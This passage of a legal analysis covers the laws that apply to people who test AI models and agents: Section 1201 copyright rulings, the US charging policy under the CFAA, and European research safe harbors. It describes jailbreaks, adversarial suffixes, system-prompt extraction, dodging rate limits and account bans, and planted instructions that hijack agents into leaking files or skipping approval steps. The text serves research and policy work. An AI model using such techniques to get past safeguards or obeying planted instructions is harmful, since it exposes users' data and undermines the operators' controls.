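In a 2004 case about garage door openers, the Federal Circuit held that violating Section 1201 requires some connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in 2010. Its view governs in California, where many of the big AI companies are, so a tester there can violate Section 1201 without copying anything or otherwise infringing copyright.

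### The built-in exceptions, and the ban on tools

Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into the section, three of which sound as if they should help.

- **Security testing.** A person may access a computer or network to find or fix a security flaw, if its owner or operator has authorized her.
- **Encryption research.** A person may break encryption to study its weaknesses, if she obtained the copy lawfully, needed to break it, and first made a good-faith effort to get permission. A court also considers her training and whether she told the copyright owner what she found.
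- **Reverse engineering.** A person with the right to use a program may circumvent to learn what she needs to make another, independently created program work with it.

Testers find all three exceptions narrow. The first suits a consultant whom a company has hired to check its network. The operator of a hosted agent is the AI company, and an independent tester doesn't have its permission. Someone who tests a program on her own machine owns the computer, but the exception covers access to computers, and it is doubtful that this includes unlocking somebody else's program on one. The second exception concerns flaws in encryption, so it doesn't fit a tester who decrypts a program to examine something else inside it. The third concerns compatibility. The first two also don't apply if the act breaks another law, and the statute names the CFAA, so the uncertainty about what "access" means for AI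 agents also affects copyright law.

Separate provisions ban trafficking, which means making or supplying products and services designed for circumvention. The Librarian of Congress, who grants temporary exemptions from Section 1201, cannot grant exemptions from these bans, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). A tester may therefore have permission to unlock a program but no lawful way to buy the unlocking tool, or to give hers to a colleague who wants to check the result. The ban also covers "manufacture", which read literally includes writing a tool for one's own use. That reading is open to doubt, because it would make many exemptions useless to anyone who can't break a lock without a tool and because the rest of the provision is about dealing with other people, but some risk remains.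 The permanent exceptions for security testing and encryption research do give some permission to make tools.

Describing a circumvention method is legally safer than distributing a tool. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, challenged Section 1201 on free speech grounds. During the case, the government conceded that his planned academic book, with examples of code, would not violate the trafficking ban. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the section against the broader challenge in August 2024.

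### How an exemption comes about

Because the permanent exceptions are narrow, testers mostly rely on temporary ones, which last three years. A proceeding called the triennial rulemaking produces these temporary exceptions.

1. The Copyright Office invites petitions, either to renew an existing exemption or to create or widen one. A new petition needs only what the U.S. Copyright Office's *New Petition* form calls a "short, plain statement" of what the petitioner wants to do.
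2. The Office reviews the renewal petitions. If nobody raises meaningful opposition, it recommends renewal on the old evidence. It groups the new petitions into classes and publishes them in a notice of proposed rulemaking.
3. Supporters file their full legal case and evidence. Opponents answer, supporters reply, and the Office holds hearings.
4. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, and writes a recommendation.
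5. The Librarian of Congress issues the regulation, normally on the lines the Register has recommended.

People who want an exemption bear the burden of proof. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) applies the ordinary civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence, so they must show that their claims are more likely true than not. They have to establish that copyright protects at least some of the works in the class, that what they want to do is probably not infringement, and that the ban on circumvention hinders them or is likely to within three years. They must also show that the ban itself is the cause, so their request fails if something else would stop them anyway.

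The Register also weighs five statutory factors, including the availability of copyrighted works, the effect on research and teaching, the effect on the works' market value, and anything else the Librarian considers appropriate. An exemption covers only the act of circumventing (Federal Register, 2018).

Researchers deterred by the law struggle to prove that it stopped their work. A researcher who dropped a project on her lawyer's advice has no paper to submit as evidence, and she may not want to describe in a public filing the work she was afraid to do.

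### The security research exemption since 2015

Earlier exemptions for security work covered single products, such as music CDs with dangerous copy protection in 2006 and video games in 2010. The first broad exemption came in 2015.

| Rulemaking | What changed for security researchers |
|---|---|
| 2015 | They could unlock programs on consumer devices (including voting machines), land vehicles and implanted medical devices. They had to work in a "controlled" environment and break no other law. Except for voting machines, the exemption started a year late. |
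| 2018 | The list of device types disappeared. Researchers could also work on other people's computers and networks with the owner's or operator's permission. The environment no longer had to be "controlled", only designed to avoid harm. |
| 2021 | Breaking another law no longer cost a researcher the exemption. The regulation now warns that the exemption is no defense under other laws, including the CFAA. |
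| 2024 | The Librarian renewed the exemption without widening it. |

Before the 2021 change, an AI tester whose work turned out to violate the CFAA, even on a theory that no court had yet adopted, would automatically have lost her copyright exemption too. Now a court can consider each law separately.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* contains the conditions now in force. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer or network whose owner or operator has agreed. Her only purpose must be good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. She must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public, use what she learns primarily to make those devices or their users safer, and not use or keep it in a way that helps people infringe copyright. She doesn't need a university post or have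 to report the flaw to the maker, although other protections for good-faith research differ on such points.

### The petition for AI research

In the 2024 cycle, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass the safeguards on generative AI models to study bias and share their methods. He proposed no regulatory text and did not appear at the hearings. Better organized supporters soon took over the case: the bug bounty company HackerOne, the industry group Hacking Policy Council, the advocacy firm OpenPolicy, and a team of academic researchers.

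The petitioners asked for a much broader exemption, covering computer programs on any device "on which an AI system operates", for good-faith research into "trustworthiness". That term covered discrimination, infringement, toxic output and other harms as well as security. They wanted the broader scope because the existing exemption requires a security flaw, and a model that treats applicants differently by race may not have a security flaw in the usual sense. Senator Mark Warner and officials in the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote letters stressing the value of research on whether AI is trustworthy and safe.

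Three groups opposed the petition: ACT, an app developers' association; the bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II. The disc licensors worried that the class would include televisions and players with AI features. A lawyer for Joint Creators II told the hearing that the class could apply to "any computer under the sun". The opponents also said that the supporters had not identified the locks they wanted to bypass, that terms of service were the real obstacle, and that Congress and other agencies, which were already working on AI, should act first.

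The objection that the class was too broad had some force, and the Register, Shira Perlmutter, narrowed it before judging it. The supporters' evidence concerned generative AI that companies offer over the internet, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, so she considered only programs in hosted systems of that kind. She also pointed out a flaw in the draft text, which would have required the operator's authorization even though the complaint was that operators refuse to give it.

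She agreed with supporters of the narrowed class that trustworthiness research was valuable. She also agreed that if it raised a copyright question at all, every factor favored fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent. But she recommended refusal, on two grounds.

### First ground: the platforms are closed

The supporters had described suspended accounts, bans on email addresses and credit cards, and models that changed without notice in the middle of a study. The Register concluded that all of these problems come from a company's control of its own servers and would continue without Section 1201. As evidence, she quoted a paper in which some of the academic supporters proposed that companies adopt safe harbors but conceded that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions".

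The evidence of harm was thin. *MasterKey*, a study of jailbreaks, cut back its tests on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to suspension. But it tested four American chatbots without reporting any trouble, and it did not mention Section 1201 as a reason for stopping tests on any chatbot. Another researcher reported that Midjourney banned him twice while he studied whether its images copied films. He opened two more accounts and finished the work. Midjourney closed those too and kept his fees, but nobody threatened him with a Section 1201 claim.

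U.S. Copyright Office records show that NTIA disagreed about the evidence, giving weight to academics who said that Section 1201 deterred them apart from any risk to their accounts. NTIA also argued that terms of service don't make the statute irrelevant, because breaking a contract may have milder consequences for a researcher than violating Section 1201. That is a good reply for someone who could withstand losing an account but not a lawsuit. The Register answered that she had seen no concrete example of research that the section had stopped, and that this counted for more because she doubted a claim would succeed.

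### Second ground: the conduct is probably not circumvention

**Accounts.** A login is an access control, and the Register accepted that breaking into one could violate the section. But the supporters described researchers who open a new account after a ban, or borrow a colleague's. Those people type in a valid password, and the login lets them in as designed. In the Register's view, a person who deceives a company to get credentials, or uses them against its terms, hasn't circumvented anything under the statute. She added in a footnote that this was "not an approval of this conduct." She cited five trial-court decisions on the point. In the earliest, from 2004, a company had entered a rival's web service with a password the rival had issued to someone else.

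**Rate limits** cap how many requests a user may send in a given time. The Register reasoned that they only make users wait, and don't require them to apply any information or process. The supporters mentioned two techniques. One is a program that pauses for longer after each refusal, which obeys the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to write one. The other is switching between internet addresses so that the requests seem to come from different places. For this second technique, the Register relied on a 2016 decision in which an Indiana court found that blocking traffic from certain cloud providers did not effectively control access, since people could still reach the site through other providers. NTIA agreed with the Register about accounts as well as rate limits.

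The Register sorted algorithmic safeguards into filters on the model's inputs and outputs, hidden instructions that the company adds to the user's prompt, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. She found that none of these is an access control, because none requires the user to supply anything to gain access. On the evidence before her, a "near infinite variety of prompts" would pass the filters. The line between what passes and what doesn't is also unclear. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them.

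Even if safeguards counted as locks, she did not think that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent them, because the system processes a cleverly worded prompt just as it processes any other. An attack that adds a string of apparently random characters to the prompt came closest to traditional circumvention, but she doubted that even this impairs the safeguard any more than clever wording does. Retraining a model on new data can also weaken its safeguards but, unlike breaking a lock, this sometimes happens by accident.

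NTIA disagreed with the Register about system prompts, the hidden text in which a company tells its model how to behave. Companies often train the model not to reveal this text, and NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract it would be circumvention. This example is stronger than the ones about harmful answers, because the system prompt is itself a text that the company keeps behind a barrier and that copyright may protect. The Register relied on her general view of jailbreaks and did not address that difference.

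NTIA also asked her to read the existing security exemption as covering some trustworthiness research. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to widen that exemption. She added that she would have "significant reservations" about any exemption for use on other people's servers, given the risk of abuse and the cost of running AI models for uninvited users.

### What the refusal is worth

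Supporters of the proposed exemption took its denial surprisingly well. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* said AI testers had "cause to celebrate" because the Office had confirmed that common research techniques don't violate Section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, a senior lawyer at the Office, explaining that the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research: "it simply is not within the scope of 1201".

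Conduct outside the statute needs no permission, which is in one way better than having an exemption that expires after three years and comes with conditions. The Register noted that granting an exemption could imply that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law.

But "outside the statute" is an agency's opinion, which does not bind courts. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2024, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law merely because it is reasonable. The Register also hedged, writing that the section was "unlikely" to apply and that the record was thin. A company suing a tester can argue that its safeguards work differently from those the Register considered.

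Companies bring such claims over automated access. Techdirt reported that Reddit sued SerpApi, a firm that collects search results, and the AI search company Perplexity under Section 1201, and that Google also sued SerpApi. A judge dismissed Google's case in July 2026 but left Google free to try again. Even when the defendant wins, months of litigation are harder on a graduate student than on a company with lawyers.

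An older Ninth Circuit decision is also unfavorable to testers. Blizzard, the maker of the online game World of Warcraft, used a program called Warden to scan players' computers for bots and shut out those who used them. MDY sold a bot that avoided detection. In 2010 the court held that Warden effectively controlled access to the live game and that MDY had violated the trafficking ban. Warden also required no password. It let players in if it found nothing forbidden on their computers, which is roughly what an input filter does with a prompt. A court could distinguish the two because Warden guarded a creative work, while a chatbot's filter may guard nothing that copyright protects. Still, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning is binding in California, unlike the Register's.

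The 2024 record was also about chatbots, and the Register wasn't sure that a person who types prompts to a hosted model gets access to any copyrighted work. That doubt is much weaker for agents, because an agent that manages an inbox can open emails, reports and photographs, nearly all of which are copyrighted. If planted text makes the agent send a report to a stranger, the stranger has plainly gained access to the work. But the agent used a valid login, so on the Register's reasoning about accounts there was no circumvention. An approval step is a harder case. If a product won't open a folder until the user clicks "allow", it requires a process before anyone can get at the files, and an injection that makes the agent skip the click looks a lot like bypassing that process. No court has decided such a case.

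This worry doesn't affect a tester who hijacks her own agent with her own page (case 1). She wrote the dummy file and owns its copyright, so she has the authority to bypass its protection. The Register's view of jailbreaks also helps her, because the planted text passes through the model like any other text. The exception is a hijack that gets the agent to reveal its system prompt, on which the Register and NTIA disagreed.

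Copyright law is the smallest legal risk for the banned tester who opens a second account (case 5). The Register's reasoning protects her if she opens a new account with a valid password, and NTIA reached the same conclusion. She would lose that protection if she forged a login token or broke the password check. Her serious legal risks still come from the CFAA and the contract she accepted when she signed up.

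### Agents on the tester's own machine

The Register's reasoning doesn't easily apply to an agent that runs on the user's computer. She left such systems out because she had seen no evidence of trouble with them. Researchers already favored models they could download, such as Meta's Llama 2, because nobody could close their accounts for testing them, but those models came unlocked. Makers of commercial agents often have reasons to encrypt parts of what they install on customers' machines, and the statute gives "decrypt an encrypted work" as an example of circumvention.

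A tester working on a hosted agent probably doesn't circumvent any access controls. If she did, the security exemption would be little use to her, because the company owns the servers and hasn't agreed to the testing. A tester working on a local agent may well circumvent access controls, but she can use the exemption because she owns the device.

The tester who decrypts part of an agent on her own computer (case 6) easily meets the exemption's conditions. She acquired the device lawfully. A way to bypass the user-approval step is clearly a security flaw, whereas a tester who looks for bias or toxic output would first have to argue that these count as security flaws. She can avoid harming other people by working with dummy files, and she doesn't share the decrypted code. The exemption doesn't cancel a license term that forbids reverse engineering, so the maker could still sue her for breach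 of contract. If she publishes the decryption program along with her findings, the trafficking ban also applies.

Small changes to the facts would weaken her position. If the computer belongs to her employer, she may need the employer's permission. If she wants to know whether the agent treats customers differently by race, the exemption may not apply, because its text requires a security flaw. Many local agents also send each request to a model on the company's servers, and the exemption covers only her work on the laptop. If she finds a secret key to those servers in the decrypted code and uses it, she is accessing the company's computers without permission and may also face liability under the CFAA.

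### The 2027 cycle

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office published its notice of proposed rulemaking, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, on October 28, 2026, after reviewing 43 renewal petitions. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption but one. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) confirms that the exemption for good-faith security research is among those on the fast track for renewal. The tester in case 6 can therefore expect her protection to continue, although the Librarian has not yet adopted the new rule.

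The exception is medical device repair. Manufacturers and entertainment trade groups opposed renewing that exemption, and the manufacturers' association AdvaMed filed sworn declarations from device executives. The Office decided that the new evidence might make the old record unreliable, so the exemption's supporters have to argue their case again. An opponent of security research could challenge renewal the same way in a later cycle, perhaps with evidence about what people have done with decrypted AI agents.

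The Office grouped 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions, together with the contested medical renewal, into ten proposed classes. Those that Gayed names concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. Van der Sar, in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*, describes proposals to let people copy discs they own. None of these concerns AI testing or security research, but the two accounts don't list all ten classes, so one of the others could. The passage on AI that Gayed highlights in the notice concerns training data rather than testing. In it, the Office confirmed that an existing exemption lets researchers at nonprofit institutions bypass locks to compile such data.

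Supporters of the proposed classes must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, which is also the deadline for neutral comments. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. Public hearings follow in the spring.

The deadline for new petitions was August 24, 2026, so anyone who missed it must wait for the cycle leading to October 2030. In 2024 the Register invited AI researchers to return if they could show that Section 1201 was hindering their research. Their best chance is probably a petition about agents that run on users' own machines, where locks actually restrict access to the software and research on bias or other non-security harms may have no exemption. They would need to identify a particular lock and find a researcher willing to say on the record that she dropped a project because of Section 1201, not because she feared losing her account.

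## Good faith: prosecution policy, reform bills and foreign statutes

The copyright exemption for testing locked programs applies only to good-faith research, and most other legal protections for testers depend on the same idea. Good-faith research is testing that aims only to find or fix flaws and is designed to avoid harm. Laws and policies define it differently, so a tester can meet one definition and fail another.

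### Four definitions

Both American definitions come from wording that the Register of Copyrights recommended in 2021 for the security research exemption. In May 2022 the Justice Department adapted it for deciding whom to charge under the CFAA. The department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its handbook for prosecutors, protects a person who accesses a computer "solely" to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw in good faith. The researcher must work in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and use what she learns primarily to improve the safety of the class of devices, machines or online services the computer belongs to, or of the people who use them.

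The department's small edits to the exemption's wording help people who test AI agents. The exemption requires an "environment" designed to avoid harm, which suggests a laboratory. The department changed the word to "manner", which suits a test on a live service. It also added online services, where most agents run, to the devices and machines that the findings are expected to benefit.

Belgium and Portugal have gone further, with statutes that let people test a system without its owner's permission if they meet certain conditions. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *FAQ on the legal vulnerability reporting procedure* sets out Belgium's conditions, which come from a law of April 2024. Portugal's are in Decree-Law 125/2025. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* says this law recognizes that useful testing sometimes crosses technical boundaries without explicit authorization.

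| | US copyright exemption | US charging policy | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith | The same | No intent to defraud or harm | Only to find flaws and improve security, without improper financial gain |
| **Manner** | On a lawfully acquired device, or with the system owner's agreement | No separate limit | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw | Proportionate methods |
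| **Avoiding harm** | An environment designed to avoid harm | A manner designed to avoid any harm | No disruption of services, deletion of data or foreseeable damage | No disruption of services or damage to data |
| **Use of findings** | Primarily to make such devices or their users safer; no help to copyright infringers | Primarily to make such devices, machines or online services, or their users, safer | Report to the organization and the state within 24 and 72 hours; no publication without the state's consent | Report immediately; delete the data within 10 days of a fix |

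The American definitions depend mostly on the tester's intentions and how she planned the work, while the European ones depend more on acts that others can check afterwards, such as when an email was sent. Neither approach is stricter in every case. A tester who is partly curious and partly hoping to impress an employer has no intent to harm, so she passes the Belgian test of purpose, but a hostile American prosecutor could argue that she wasn't acting "solely" to find a flaw. If she reports the flaw after a week, she has missed the Belgian deadline but no American one.

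### What the Justice Department has promised

Under Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing good-faith security research and intended to. They must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the act. If that section advises against a charge of exceeding authorized access, only the Deputy Attorney General's office can approve it.

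The same chapter contains a second protection that doesn't depend on good faith. The department won't bring a case that rests solely on a breach of the terms of a web service open to the public. To charge someone with exceeding authorized access, prosecutors must show that code or configuration separates the part of the computer she entered from the parts open to her, and that she knew the facts that made her access unauthorized. The department thus settled for its own cases much of what the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*. It kept an exception for people whose permission the owner has expressly withdrawn, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that they received and understood. That exception could apply to the banned tester who opens a second account (case 5).

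The policy is much more useful as advice to prosecutors than as protection for testers. It ends with a statement that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a tester who is charged anyway can't use it to get the case dismissed. State prosecutors can ignore it, and the governor of Missouri wanted a state case against the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* reporter. Companies can ignore it too. Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* points out that the revision doesn't affect civil liability, and expresses doubt that it changed much in how the department picks its cases. This is hard to check because nobody outside the department sees the cases it declines.

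In May 2026, the Justice Manual still contained the policy, marked as updated in 2022. The US Department of Justice has moved its press release, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, to an archive of possibly outdated material, but this is not a repeal. A later attorney general could withdraw the policy without asking Congress. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a test that seemed safe when the tester ran it might become riskier if the policy were withdrawn, though she would have a decent argument that punishing her for relying on it is unfair.

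#### Testing for something other than security

Agent hijacking is a security flaw on any ordinary reading, because it lets an outsider use access that belongs to the user. Testing for bias or toxic output fits the department's definition as poorly as it fits the copyright exemption. The definition requires the testing to target a "security flaw or vulnerability", and it mentions "safety" only in the part about how the researcher uses her findings. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds inaccuracy and intimate synthetic images to the problems that existing protections may not cover.

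By late 2024, the department had announced that it was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws. The policy is dated 2022, which suggests that the department has not added this protection to its handbook. A researcher who tests an agent for racial bias can still rely on the promise about terms of service. That is probably enough if she only types prompts into her own account, but she has less protection if her test reaches someone else's.

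The definition also leaves a gap for people who plant text. It covers "accessing a computer", but a tester's best answer to an access charge is that planting text isn't access. If a prosecutor instead charges her with intentional damage, which requires no access, she can't comfortably argue both that she never accessed the computer and that she accessed it in good faith. She would have to rely on the prosecutor's good sense to apply the policy anyway, since its purpose covers her.

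### Proposals to change the act itself

The best-known reform bill is Aaron's Law, which Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced in 2013. They named it after Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who killed himself that January while facing federal charges for downloading millions of academic articles through MIT's network. The bill would have removed the phrase "exceeds authorized access" and defined unauthorized access as obtaining information by knowingly circumventing a technological or physical barrier. It would also have stopped prosecutors from stacking some charges and penalties. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2015, but neither version reached a vote.

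Supporters of narrowing "authorization" argued that a company should not be able to create a crime by editing its terms of service. Prosecutors answered that the worst leaks often come from insiders who bypass no barrier, such as a bank clerk who looks up customers with her own password and sells their details. A senior Justice Department lawyer told Congress in 2011 that a narrower statute would make such people difficult or impossible to prosecute. In January 2015 the Obama administration proposed the reverse of Aaron's Law. Its draft would have covered people who use permitted access for a purpose they know the owner forbids, if the information was worth more than $5,000, came from a government computer or furthered a felony. The blogger Dissent (2016), in *Department Releases Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters*, reproduced a statement in which the department was still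 asking for "targeted updates" to the act.

*Van Buren* then gave reformers much of what they wanted without a vote in Congress. Aaron's Law would still settle whether a written rule alone can make access unauthorized. It would help agent testers less than its reputation suggests, because a company could describe its filters against planted instructions as a technological barrier, and a successful hijack as a way around it. The bill also focused on access and would leave the damage offense unchanged.

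**Limits on civil suits** would address threats from companies' lawyers, the people most likely to threaten a tester. A 2011 Senate data privacy bill would have barred CFAA suits in which the only ground for calling access unauthorized was the breach of an agreement, such as terms of service. The bill left committee but never became law. Businesses had reason to dislike it, since employers were using the CFAA against departing staff who took files, and platforms were using it against scrapers. They could still have sued under contract and trade secret law, but a CFAA claim gives a company a route into federal court and lets it cite a criminal statute in a demand letter. The 2011 wording would help a tester in a dispute over her own account, but not if she hijacked someone else's agent, because the complaint would then involve more than a broken agreement.

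**An affirmative defense for research** would give testers an argument that a judge has to consider, which the charging policy doesn't. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a House bill of 2017 and 2019, would have given companies under attack a similar defense for breaking into the attacker's computers, if they told the FBI first. It expressly left injured parties free to sue. A research defense on that model would also leave testers open to lawsuits, and it would help a tester only after she had been investigated and had probably hired a lawyer. An outright exclusion from the offense would be better for her, because in a criminal trial the prosecutor would have to prove that her work fell outside it. Prosecutors object to both, mainly because intruders would claim to be researchers, which also worries the British government.

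*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on the most capable models and found no safe harbor for security research that uses AI. The bills regulate developers. Michigan's HB 4668, for example, requires large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". That duty gives a developer a reason to cut off customers who use its model to write attacks, including many honest testers.

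### Belgium: permission in exchange for a report

Belgium has had a legal reporting procedure since 2023. Within 24 hours of discovering a potential flaw, a tester must send at least a short notice to both the organization responsible for the system and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a government agency. The full report, with the steps to reproduce the flaw, is due within 72 hours. Both periods start when the tester should reasonably have known that she had found a potential flaw, after a fair time for checking. The time for checking matters for AI agents because an attack that worked twice in forty attempts may take days to confirm.

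Under the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB*, a tester who can demonstrate a vulnerability on a small scale may not extend her research to see how far she can get. She should delete the data she collected within a reasonable time after reporting. The agency may consider some acts disproportionate, including phishing, spamming, social engineering (tricking people), installing malicious software and guessing passwords. It advises her to identify herself while she works, for example with a marker in her web traffic, and to keep logs. She needs a written agreement to test a few bodies, including the police, the defense ministry and the most sensitive nuclear sites.

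A tester who meets every condition has a defense under both criminal and civil law, which is more than any American instrument offers. The protection covers a fixed list of offenses, including unauthorized access, altering data and breach of professional secrecy. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), the 2024 law replaced a broader exemption with that list. Anything the tester does beyond what is necessary remains punishable. Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* adds that the system's owner need not be an organization regulated under European cybersecurity rules, so in principle the protection covers testing a small company's assistant as well as a bank's.

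The protection gives the tester a defense only in Belgium, even if part of the system is abroad. A Belgian company's AI agent may well run on a model in Virginia, where that defense would not apply.

The least popular condition is that a tester needs the agency's consent to publish, which she gets by default if the agency hasn't refused within 90 days of her request. In a talk at WHY2025 (2025), a Dutch hacker camp, a data protection consultant who had helped start the Netherlands' own disclosure policy complained that Belgium had threatened to revoke his permission to discuss "an abstract vulnerability class". Agent attacks make this problem worse because one template can work on nine models. A ban on discussing what it did to a Belgian product could suppress a warning that every other developer needs.

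There is little evidence that the Belgian law works. The agency keeps a "Wall of Fame" of the people who send it the best reports, so some people use the procedure, but they might have looked for flaws without it. Showing an effect would require comparing reports or lawsuits from before and after 2023.

### Portugal: a similar bargain, with faster notice

Portugal published its decree-law on December 4, 2025, and Garrigues' *New legal framework for cybersecurity* gives April 3, 2026 as the date it takes effect. The decree-law added an article to the country's cybercrime law on "Acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity", in the wording of Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. The tester must immediately report the flaw to the system's owner, the national cybersecurity center and whoever is responsible for any personal data involved. The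 tester must also keep any information obtained confidential and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*, delete it within ten days of a fix.

The article bans some methods outright, including phishing, social engineering and installing malicious software, whereas the Belgian agency lists them only as probably disproportionate. This makes the law easier to follow but less forgiving. The law has applied only since April 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect, particularly because success would mean that people face no legal action, which is hard to observe.

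### Germany and the United Kingdom: promises

Germany's Justice Ministry published a draft bill in November 2024. Under it, unauthorized access would no longer be a crime if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity agency, and if the access was necessary to find the flaw. The draft set no deadline in hours for reporting and did not mention payment. It also proposed heavier sentences for serious cases of data theft, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

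The ministry had in mind people like the programmer whom a court in Jülich fined €3,000 in January 2024. While looking into a fault for a customer, he had found a password in a software company's program, used it to enter the company's database, and found the data of many other people exposed. Under the draft, the dispute would have been about whether he needed to open the database to establish the flaw.

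The governing coalition broke up within days of the draft's publication, and parliament did not pass the draft before the February 2025 election. The next coalition promised in its founding agreement to provide legal certainty for security researchers. In December 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's coverage of the Portuguese reform still cited the ministry's draft as the German measure.

The United Kingdom has discussed reform for longer. Its Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime, with no exception for research. In a 2020 survey by CyberUp, a campaign for reform, 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports the survey and the case of Simon Whittaker, a Belfast consultant. Police came to his home in 2017 after wrongly connecting his research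 with WannaCry, a worm that had disabled hospital computers.

Ministers have moved slowly. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected a defense on the ground that criminals could exploit it as a loophole. That December the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one. In February 2026 he answered a question by referring to an "ongoing review" (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The next day the opposition proposed an amendment to make the government review the need for a defense within a year (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May the King's Speech included reform in a planned National Security Bill.

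The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that officials had told people the defense would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. A researcher would have to carry out the test herself and stop as soon as she identified a flaw. She would also have to be a British national and hold an accreditation that about 300 people have, roughly 0.4% of the country's security workforce. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal.

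The plan is narrow because scanning does little harm and a short list of accredited people gives criminals almost no chance of passing as researchers. But owners usually want proof before they fix anything, and a researcher who must stop at the first sign of a flaw can't supply it. The plan would be close to useless for agent hijacking, because the only way to learn whether an agent obeys a planted instruction is to let it read one, which scanning can't do. The plan also left open whether a test that an AI agent runs on a researcher's behalf counts as the researcher's own.

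The wait may be long, since a senior officer quoted in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) expects another part of the same reform, court orders that restrict suspected hackers, in late 2027 or early 2028. Meanwhile, the Home Office accepts reports of flaws in its own systems, without paying for them, and tells researchers not to break any law. The Record observed that the 1990 act makes this warning awkward.

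### The intruder who claims to be a researcher

Some intruders will certainly claim to be researchers if the law depends on their state of mind. Someone caught with copied customer files has every reason to do so. The Justice Department anticipated this and gave extortion as an example of bad faith. Its policy doesn't cover someone who looks for security holes in order to extort a system's owner, even if he calls it research.

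The conditions in Belgium and Portugal are a better test of good faith than any definition of motive, because most of them are hard to satisfy after the event. An intruder who wants to keep his access secret can't also report it within 24 hours. The Belgian agency recommends reporting before the organization starts to resist or the police open an investigation. If legislators made that a requirement, an intruder who reported only after being detected would get no protection. He could still report a small flaw to cover a larger theft, but the theft would remain a crime because it wasn't necessary to find the flaw.

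Serious intruders are far from meeting these conditions, as the 2024 hack of Transport for London shows. According to Poireault, the attack cost the agency an estimated £29 million in damages and £10 million in lost income, and the two young men responsible each got five and a half years in prison. They could not have defended an attack on that scale as proportionate testing under any of the laws compared here.

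British industry groups add that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States have more permissive regimes and have reported no difficulty in prosecuting cybercriminals. This evidence is weak because it comes from campaigners and nobody seems to have looked for failed prosecutions. But prosecutors have reason to publicize a case they lost to someone who falsely claimed to be a researcher, and the British ministers who fear this loophole have not cited one.

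The objection is stronger for planted text than for an ordinary break-in. Hidden instructions can sit on a web page for months before an agent reads them, and until then their author has no discovery to report. A thief could plant text, keep whatever arrives, and claim when arrested that he was about to report it. Requiring testers to register with an agency before planting anything where strangers' agents might read it would remove that excuse, because anyone who hadn't registered would be easy to tell apart from an honest tester. Registration would delay honest testers somewhat, which seems a modest burden for tests that involve the public.

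### The colleague and the forum

**The colleague who agreed (case 2)** gets different results under different definitions. The tester emails hidden instructions to a friend, whose employer doesn't know about the test. If the instructions ask for one dummy file, her test fits the Justice Department's policy well, since her purpose is to find a flaw and she has designed the test to avoid harm. The policy does not require that involving the employer be necessary. The copyright exemption requires permission from the system's owner or operator, so it would not cover her, though she has probably not circumvented a lock and so doesn't need it.

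Under Belgian law, she doesn't need the employer's permission, but she must prove that the test was necessary. If she could have shown the same flaw with her own account and her own page, the workplace test was unnecessary. If the flaw depends on how the employer set up the assistant's permissions, only the workplace test can reveal it. Her email isn't phishing in the usual sense, because the friend knows what it contains. She must then notify the employer and the agency within 24 hours. If the model's maker or the company that sells the assistant is also responsible, she must notify each organization separately. Portugal would treat her much the same but give her less time. Germany's draft would probably protect her if she meant to inform the employer. The British plan would not, because she isn't scanning anything.

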